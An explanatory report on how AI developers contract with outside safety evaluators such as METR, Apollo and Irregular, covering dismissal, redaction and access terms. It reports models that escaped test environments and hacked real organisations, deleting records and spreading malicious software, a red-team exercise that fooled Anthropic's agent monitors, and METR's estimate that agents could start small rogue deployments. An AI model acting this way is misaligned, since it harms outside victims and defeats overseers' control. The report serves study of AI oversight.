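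OpenAI's terms also moved that way during the year. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

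In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's summary of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

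The companies have thus given up some control over what certain evaluators write, but still largely control what evaluators see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving the members of many assessors' teams and for setting different terms for each assessor. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not already on the approved list.

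### A bad result one week before release

Suppose an evaluator agrees to test a model for $400,000. It has finished 80% of the work and sent no invoices. On a Monday, one week before the planned release, it tells the developer that the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks failed in 30 of 100 attempts. The numbers are invented, but the terms are those described above.

Under Anthropic's supplier form, the developer could fix the safeguards or postpone the release. It could also dismiss the evaluator by email that afternoon. It would then owe $320,000 for the completed work and save the other $80,000. The evaluator would have to hand over its results and could not publish the finding, pass it to a successor or announce its dismissal. Whistleblower laws might protect a report to the authorities, regardless of the contract.

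The developer could instead allege that the testing fell below a professional standard and terminate for breach of warranty. It would then owe only for work already accepted and invoiced, which here is nothing. The evaluator could sue for its fee, but a court would struggle to judge the quality of the work. Even if the developer never made the allegation, the risk of losing $320,000 might affect how the evaluator worded its report.

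If the evaluator published anyway and the developer lost $5 million in sales, the developer could claim the whole amount, more than twelve times the fee, provided it could show that the breach caused the loss.

Customers are usually reluctant to leave a supplier if doing so would interrupt the service, but a developer facing unfavorable findings may welcome the interruption. Under these terms the developer also pays no exit fee and has little to migrate, so it loses almost nothing by dismissing the evaluator unless the dismissal becomes public.

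The evaluator has one legitimate way around the restriction. After the release, it could attack the public model with tests it had written before the contract. It would have a good argument for publishing the new results, because the supplier form exempts independently developed information from confidentiality, but users would already have the model by then.

Under OpenAI's published excerpts, an evaluator is in a similar position before release. Its result comes from an unreleased model, so it needs permission to publish, and OpenAI can release the model on schedule. After release, the evaluator's freedom to publish depends largely on which contract it signed. One excerpt exempts research results obtained from the public version, while another requires approval for every publication.

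If the developer had agreed to the practices SecureBio describes, it could have asked the evaluator to leave out confidential details, but not the failure rate. The evaluator could have published its own report alongside the developer's. If the developer had cut off access on Tuesday, the report would have disclosed how long access lasted and whether that weakened the conclusions. Readers would then have had a clue that something had gone wrong.

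Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, even if the public version has cuts. The board could then delay the release, but the evaluator could not block it under any of these terms.

### Should an evaluator be hard to dismiss?

Evaluators have asked for protection against this kind of response. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for protection from retaliation, Reuters reported. The complaint predates embedded evaluation. At a 2024 workshop described by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of such protection among the barriers facing AI auditors.

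Developers have good reasons, however, to want contracts they can end easily. Evaluators can make dangerous mistakes, as when a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, a contractor that OpenAI used, let models reach the public internet. An embedded evaluator may also leak valuable code, and a badly designed test can raise a false alarm that might delay a model needlessly. An evaluator that was very hard to dismiss would have less incentive to avoid these problems.

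A clause that permits dismissal only for stated causes is the obvious compromise, but how well it works depends on which causes it lists. If "professional quality" is one of them, a developer looking for a pretext will usually find something to criticise. If the list covers only provable misconduct, such as leaking secrets or skipping agreed tests, the developer may have to keep an evaluator whose work is merely poor.

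Such a clause also does not protect the evaluator from losing future work. In the earlier invented example, an unwelcome finding had an expected cost to the evaluator of $800,000 in lost business. Suppose a fifth of that loss comes from the current contract and the rest from the chance that the developer will not hire the evaluator again. Even perfect protection against dismissal would then reduce the expected cost by only $160,000, leaving $640,000.

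A developer can also make the job impossible without dismissing the evaluator, by refusing to approve a team member or withholding data. Charnock and colleagues propose that the parties agree access rights in advance and that the developer be required to give the evaluator reasons for refusing any further request. A clause that protects an evaluator from dismissal would need to treat the withdrawal of agreed access as a dismissal, or the developer could easily get around the clause.

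The second common proposal would require the developer to report the dismissal and its reasons to an outside body, and the evaluator could reply in confidence. Trade secrets would be less of an obstacle. Over time the body might notice patterns, such as three developers complaining about the same evaluator, which would suggest careless work, or one developer dismissing three evaluators after bad results, which would suggest retaliation.

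It is less clear who would receive the notice. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious unresolved concerns to a company's board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to government if that fails. An evaluator can reach a board quickly, but the board is responsible for the company that dismissed the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, which would suit the task well but would first have to be created. In Europe, the AI Office might be a candidate. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise it on independence requirements for evaluators. In the example, notice given after the dismissal would come too late whichever body received it, because the release was only a week away.

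Publishing the reason for a dismissal is cheaper and needs no new institution. METR can already object publicly to excessive redactions at Anthropic, and Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Extending these rights to dismissal would be a small step. A developer could still give a bland reason, such as a change in testing priorities, so the evaluator would need a right to reply. Readers might then have two conflicting accounts and no evidence to judge them by, particularly if the evaluation results stayed confidential.

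A right to publish after dismissal is probably worth more to the public than protection from dismissal. A contract could let the developer remove an evaluator's access immediately, but require the developer to pay for completed work and preserve the evaluator's right to publish its findings, subject to narrow redactions. A neutral party could hold a copy of the evaluator's notes so that dismissal would not destroy the evidence. The developer could then dismiss an evaluator that was careless or leaked information, but would gain little by dismissing an honest one. A careless evaluator might still publish a bad report, but the developer could respond publicly and other experts could examine the methods.

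This arrangement would still leave the developer free to choose someone else next time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as reliant on the goodwill of a few companies, and some evidence suggests that this affects how evaluators write. After METR and Redwood investigated an OpenAI security incident in 2026, they stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Reuters reports that they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators to investigate future incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. METR works without a fee, so the pressure came from the prospect of losing access. Better dismissal terms would not remove this pressure while developers decide which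 evaluators get access.

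## METR: evaluation without a fee, on access the lab can withdraw

METR's most valuable work requires unreleased models and internal data, which a developer can simply stop providing even though it pays METR no fee.

### From confidential pilots to public reports

METR started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and took its present name as a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. That March, it had reported on its first tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later explained why this work was not an audit, although some people had taken it for one. Non-disclosure agreements covered the pilot tests, so METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. No one had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to release the models.

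The access was also limited. OpenAI let the team test several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could work with longer texts and was better at solving some problems. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), so the team may have missed abilities that ordinary use did not bring out. METR wrote that evaluators needed formal arrangements with commitments on access, and that it did not yet have any such arrangements.

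METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can therefore test a released model without permission, but needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release or to learn how the company uses it internally.

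### What METR takes from AI companies

METR gets most of its income from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In late 2025 METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money soon.

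METR does accept "significant free tokens" from these companies, which let it use their models free of charge for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could use donated money to pay for access to public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

Developers take a risk when they share secrets with METR. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A worse breach would give a developer good reason to cut off METR's access, and a developer that already wanted to do so could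 use a minor breach as a pretext.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) could cause serious harm inside the companies that built them.

The companies let METR see the models' written reasoning and told it how they used agents internally. Some also privately reported incidents of misbehaviour. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR inferred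 that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It said the breadth of its analysis and depth of its access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

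The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements behind the exercise. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve what non-public evidence METR published, according to METR posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Control over evidence is less intrusive than control over conclusions, but a company could still leave an unwelcome conclusion in the report and remove the facts that would have persuaded a sceptical reader.

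The format probably made the companies more willing to take part. The main conclusions covered all four together, so none had to fear an alarming headline about itself alone. The exercise also examined companies rather than a single model about to go on sale, so a bad result was less likely to delay a launch. But pooled conclusions can hide one company's carelessness when the other three are careful. METR wants to repeat such assessments periodically.

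### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic had invited the investigation. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone is prepared for them. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

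Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, lists what METR could examine:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- figures on the computing power used in training, and on how efficiently Anthropic used it
- counts of code written, and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
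- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a broad range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones

Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based its central estimate on an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current speed-up but called that number very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls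 in which staff reported that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone would also fit a more reassuring account, in which abilities jumped once and otherwise improved at the old pace. The unreleased models' scores rule that out, and METR could include them only because Anthropic shared them.

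METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary. METR acknowledged there that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it.

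The redactions weaken the forecast most. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in the result. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so outside experts cannot help settle the question.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap and so worsen the risks that worried METR. This serious argument would justify some redactions even if Anthropic had no commercial rivals. But McCandlish also called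 the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic alone decided what to cut, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the cuts were needed for safety.

An independent referee could have made that judgement after reading the full text. Mowshowitz instead wants Congress to ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic to get it. METR's redaction terms would not let Anthropic refuse the subpoena.

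### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews the risk reports Anthropic writes about itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size of a staff survey and to how Anthropic framed it.

That review also showed a gap in the right to dispute redactions, because a developer that writes its own report can avoid a dispute by never including the sensitive material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied heavily on internal tests and survey data that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

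In its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data. On 5 November it announced that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

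The headline numbers use different baselines, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. Anthropic compared research with and without AI, while METR's doubling compares recent progress with progress in an earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI. METR's estimate also runs to October. METR's criticism therefore rests on the internal data it saw, and KSL reports that redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Readers learned that Anthropic's report had erred on the low side, but not by exactly how much.

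### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The embedded team that Anthropic announced in October has better terms. Its six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this programme.

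Anthropic cannot veto the team's publications, and METR can dispute a redaction in public but is not allowed to reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the permitted grounds for redaction include the same three categories that are off limits. Figures on the pace of research do not clearly fall into any of these categories. If these terms had applied to the November assessment, Anthropic might have had to leave in much more of the evidence, although the full list of grounds could be longer.

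| | Pilots of 2023 | Frontier Risk Report | November assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | No final version of GPT-4, no fine-tuning | Internal models and selected company information | Some interview topics excluded, a few requests refused | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| Developer's control over publication | Non-disclosure agreement | Approves non-public evidence | Can redact anything non-public | Can redact only narrow categories |
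| Can METR reveal that something is missing? | No right to disclose findings | No public term | Yes, and whether its findings depended on it | Yes, and can dispute the cut |
| Who can end it? | No public term | No public term | No public term | No public term |

METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the third also get access close to an employee's.

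SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs approval, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it follows AEF-1 in every assessment. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Reuters reported that the parties to the negotiations had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which could have hurt METR in particular. METR could comply with a ban on individuals by keeping separate teams, but a ban on whole organisations would force it to choose one company, and it could hardly produce another report covering four. The parties had also discussed having lab employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which might discourage staff from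 speaking frankly to the evaluators. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews.

### What it would cost a developer to shut METR out

Anthropic compared the embedded team to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The arrangements differ in that a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. No public term guarantees METR a minimum period inside Anthropic, notice before its access ends, or another assessment afterwards.

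If Anthropic ended the embedded team's access and declined to repeat the November assessment next year, it would owe METR no fee. METR could still test new Claude models after their release, but it would lose the scores of the newest unreleased ones, which had moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. It would also lose the training records that let it rule out extra computing power as the cause. METR could probably still estimate how fast Claude was improving, but it would have much less evidence to explain why.

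METR's main defence is that it could announce the refusal. That would embarrass Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable one. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's securities filing that the company intends to host embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not. But a developer can reduce access without refusing it. It could postpone the next assessment until after a busy quarter, exclude a few more topics from interviews, or assign the next assessment to another evaluator. Each of these has an innocent explanation, so METR would find it difficult to complain.

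So far, METR does not seem to have lost access by criticising Anthropic. Three months after the harsh review in May, Anthropic opened its research data to METR, and in October it gave METR the embedded team. METR published its criticism of the August report while that team was in place. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's fees would have had more to lose by doing the same.

This record covers one company over six months, when it was seeking investors and publicly supporting outside evaluation. The record also cannot show what METR chose to leave out. METR may well publish blunt conclusions and still soften some of the wording around them, as its admission about the OpenAI incident suggests.

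### Is METR hard to replace?

METR has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023, and has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A new evaluator would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, build secure systems and earn the trust of several competing companies. It could not quickly acquire METR's experience of how these developers' models have changed over the years.

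However, METR has made itself easier to replace. It released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. METR has also written that it would be happy to see others enter the field. Redwood and Apollo already do related work, and Faculty may soon have experience inside Anthropic.

Even if no substitute existed, METR would have less leverage than a sole-source compute provider. An AI company cannot train or run its models without chips, but it can carry on without an evaluator unless a law, an investor or a large customer requires an evaluation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, which should make it more awkward for them to have no evaluator at all, but a company could meet such a general promise without METR.

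METR's leverage comes mostly from its reputation. Outsiders are more likely to believe a reassuring finding from METR than one from the developer, so METR could refuse to work on bad terms and explain why. But refusing would conflict with its mission to inform the public, which usually learns more from a heavily redacted report than from no report. Mowshowitz took a similar view of the November cuts, wishing for fewer but accepting them if they were necessary for the report. A developer that expects METR to reason this way can insist on broad redaction rights.

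The October terms suggest that METR's reputation helped it negotiate. Public pressure might explain them instead, since the researchers' open letter and the reports of secretive negotiations had just appeared, but SecureBio was dealing with Anthropic amid the same publicity and still needs approval to publish. SecureBio's narrower task and the danger of revealing details about biological weapons may explain part of the difference. Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators because they must first learn how its models work and establish a working relationship, which favours an organisation with METR's history. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the current review, so SecureBio's prospects depend on the company whose report it is reviewing.

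## Irregular: one testing contractor, four AI companies

Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv, runs simulated cyberattacks that measure how well new AI models can hack. In 2026 it left some test environments connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. METR could lose access because of what it publishes. Irregular's mistake was a much better reason to drop an evaluator, but Irregular says that it lost no customers.

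In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of data. In a few runs, the model attacked real targets instead, mostly by basic means such as guessing passwords. In the worst cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records, and another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

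### How the four companies found out

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. That prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on Thursday 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by Friday. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins. On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations.

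Accounts differ on who alerted whom. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular told four AI companies in late July. The companies' statements support this for only three. The exception is Anthropic, which told Irregular, and Irregular likewise says it acted after working with a customer. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Meta also heard from Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian version of a CNBC story. Google learned at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

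The public found out more slowly. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, OpenAI followed on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own incident that week. Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* on 14 August, and said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented. On 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported the story, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Readers of Irregular's post in August could reasonably have concluded that every affected customer had already come forward.

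Anthropic's first count was also incomplete. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its July search had missed. It found the records in August while assembling material for METR to review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity, covering far more than its cybersecurity tests, and found no other cases as severe.

### Who should have checked the isolation?

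In the same July post, Anthropic attributed the open internet connection both to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different expectations of the test, while a misconfiguration suggests that they wanted the same thing and somebody set it up wrongly.

There is some evidence for each. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The source added that these evaluations typically had internet access and that each side had its own idea of how they would run. Irregular has since promised to document the setup of each test more clearly with its customers. But at a conference in London, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time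 pressure, and said that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended. Lahav disclosed few technical details, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, which reported the remarks.

The distinction would matter in a contract dispute. If Irregular promised a sealed environment, providing an open one was a breach, and the customer may have had grounds to terminate for cause. If the contract did not specify isolation, Irregular may have delivered what it promised, and Anthropic's mistake was telling its model something it had not checked.

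Irregular's contracts with the four companies are secret, so outsiders cannot tell who had to verify isolation, how quickly Irregular had to report a fault, or whether an indemnity makes it pay for the victims' losses. In early August, Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer questions about possible legal action or contact with the police, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

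Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access, and Irregular ran the machines. Neither company adequately checked that the machines matched the prompt, regardless of whose duty it was. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have done more to check the connections beforehand, watch the tests live and read the logs afterwards. It also admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a large security drive earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones.

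Irregular argues that the break-ins were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. That is a fair explanation for missing the break-ins, but a much weaker one for missing the open connection, since checking whether a machine can reach the internet does not require reading any logs. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), called such checks "basic control measures", and Lahav described the eventual fix as very straightforward.

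Customers may be partly responsible for the time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which involves thousands of simulations on several models. It has not said who sets these deadlines, but it tests models before their release, so the customer's launch date presumably matters. A customer that wants results in two days should expect its contractor to be tempted to skip checks.

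Anthropic also came to accept more responsibility for its models' behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew that judgement in September because closer study showed that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Irregular wrote in August that the main incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, a conclusion that suited its customers. Later that month, however, Lahav told The Indian Express that the models had made Irregular's error worse by acting in unexpected ways.

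### Who told the victims, and who told the public?

Anthropic took responsibility for notifying its victims. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its July post, and by September it had notified everyone affected. Google's security team contacted the three companies that Gemini had entered, Sabin reports. Google also informed the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. OpenAI did not make clear who had contacted the owner of the website its model attacked. Irregular wrote that it had "ensured" the affected parties knew.

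The companies' figures cannot be added up to get a reliable number of victims. Anthropic's first three incidents, Google's three, and one each at OpenAI and Meta would make eight organisations, but this counts at least one organisation more than once. Irregular had accidentally given a fictional target the same name as a real website, and models from several customers attacked that site. Anthropic's fourth incident involved further victims, but the company did not say how many.

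Irregular could have provided a better total but declined. When The Record asked in early August whether other customers were affected, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that Irregular could not go into further details. That was a reasonable answer about incidents it had not yet found, but it does not explain why Irregular didn't mention Google, which it says it had already notified. In its August post, Irregular also said it was respecting its customers' own disclosure processes. A confidentiality clause might also have prevented it from naming Google. The post gave the rate of incidents but not the number of simulations, so readers could not calculate the number of incidents themselves.

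Google thought it didn't need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after the test environment had failed to contain it and it had entered real systems.

A right to publish, which other evaluators have sought, would probably have achieved little here because Irregular had its own reasons to keep quiet. The public would have needed both companies to owe a duty of disclosure to a regulator or some other body outside the contract.

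### What the customers did next

| Customer | How it learned | When it told the public | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, from 23 July | 30 July and 9 September | Paused outside cybersecurity tests, then resumed them on new terms |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | Kept the partnership and planned a review of its approach to outside testing |
| Meta | From Irregular | Early August | Opened an investigation and promised a full account |
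| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Worked with Irregular on changes to its testing |

None of the four companies has announced that it dismissed Irregular, took the work in-house or invited rival bids. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they were continuing to work with Irregular. Its co-founder Omer Nevo claimed in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that relationships with customers had become stronger and that the company was discussing closer partnerships with them. Nevo has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI's public statement was also warm.

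Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of models' actions, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor reported that the company also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them.

Anthropic made the most specific changes to its terms. By 31 August it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The main ones are:

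- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the evaluator asks the model to try to escape, under close human supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for targets elsewhere.
- The prompt forbids the model to use the internet, instead of asserting that there is no connection.
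- A live monitor alerts a human and ends the run if the model goes outside the agreed scope.

These practices give most of the duties to the evaluator, which largely settles who must check the isolation in future. Anthropic writes the containment rules and the evaluator carries them out. Letting a developer set the rules for its own evaluation is usually unwise, but containment might seem a safe exception because it protects outsiders.

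The exception carries some risk, because containment affects what a test can measure. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and the UK AI Security Institute has made a similar argument. A model might therefore look less dangerous in a sealed environment than it is. Anthropic will consider exceptions with each evaluator, which gives it some influence over how realistic the tests of its own models are.

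Irregular is preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI plans to contribute. Both companies have relevant experience, but others may judge their conduct by the standard they help write. OpenAI also promised to consult government institutes, other evaluators and rival developers, which should help if those groups have real influence.

Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and lets METR read a wide range of transcripts and talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention access to Irregular's staff or systems. METR may therefore learn more about what Claude did and how Anthropic supervised the tests than about why Irregular left the connection open.

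### Could the customers have replaced Irregular?

Irregular is small for a company that four large developers rely on. Estimates of its staff in 2026 range from about 35 to 50. Investors have put in roughly $80 million and valued it at $450 million in 2025.

Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, told CNBC that Irregular was one of the few organisations able to run security tests at the highest level, and named METR and Apollo Research as others with similar expertise. Neither is a close substitute, because METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and Apollo for its work on deception. Gray Swan, a firm in Pittsburgh, also attacks models before release to find their weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute runs simulated cyberattacks, but it is a government body, so developers can't simply hire it.

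Developers can do some of the work themselves. Anthropic runs several public hacking benchmarks, but it says outside partners provide more varied scenarios than it could build alone. In-house tests also lack independence.

Whether Irregular was sole-source depends on how long each customer could wait. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for at most five and a half weeks, so it could evidently wait that long. A new contractor would have had to build realistic simulated companies and secure systems for handling unreleased models, which would probably have taken longer. A customer with a launch due the following week could not have found a replacement in time. Irregular was therefore probably close to sole-source for urgent tests, but replaceable for a customer willing to plan a year ahead.

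The customers might have stayed with Irregular even if switching had been easy, however, because it was not clear in August that any replacement would be better. Irregular had fixed the fault and had good reason to be careful. OpenAI's internal test environment had also failed. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access, and the models had taken unauthorised actions outside its tests. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking third parties during its evaluations, but METR's tests are not a replacement for Irregular's.

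The threat of dismissal could not have done much to prevent this failure. Irregular already had an incentive to avoid public mistakes before the incidents, because one mistake would put its relationships with four of the best-known AI companies at risk at once. That threat deters an operator from knowingly cutting corners, but Irregular apparently did not know that the connection was open. At most, the threat might have made it check more carefully. Customers would have reduced the risk more directly by verifying the isolation themselves.

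### One supplier's mistake or a shared weakness?

Constantin argues that the incidents were substantially one problem at one supplier, although they looked like four companies losing control of four models. On this view, customers should manage suppliers better by specifying the environment, checking it and monitoring the work. The simplicity of the fix supports this view.

The problem was broader than Irregular suggested, though. Irregular traced it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The failures also spanned several months, since the earliest known break-in was in January and Google's were in May. This suggests weak procedures at Irregular more than a single mistake, but companies that manage their suppliers well should catch weak procedures too.

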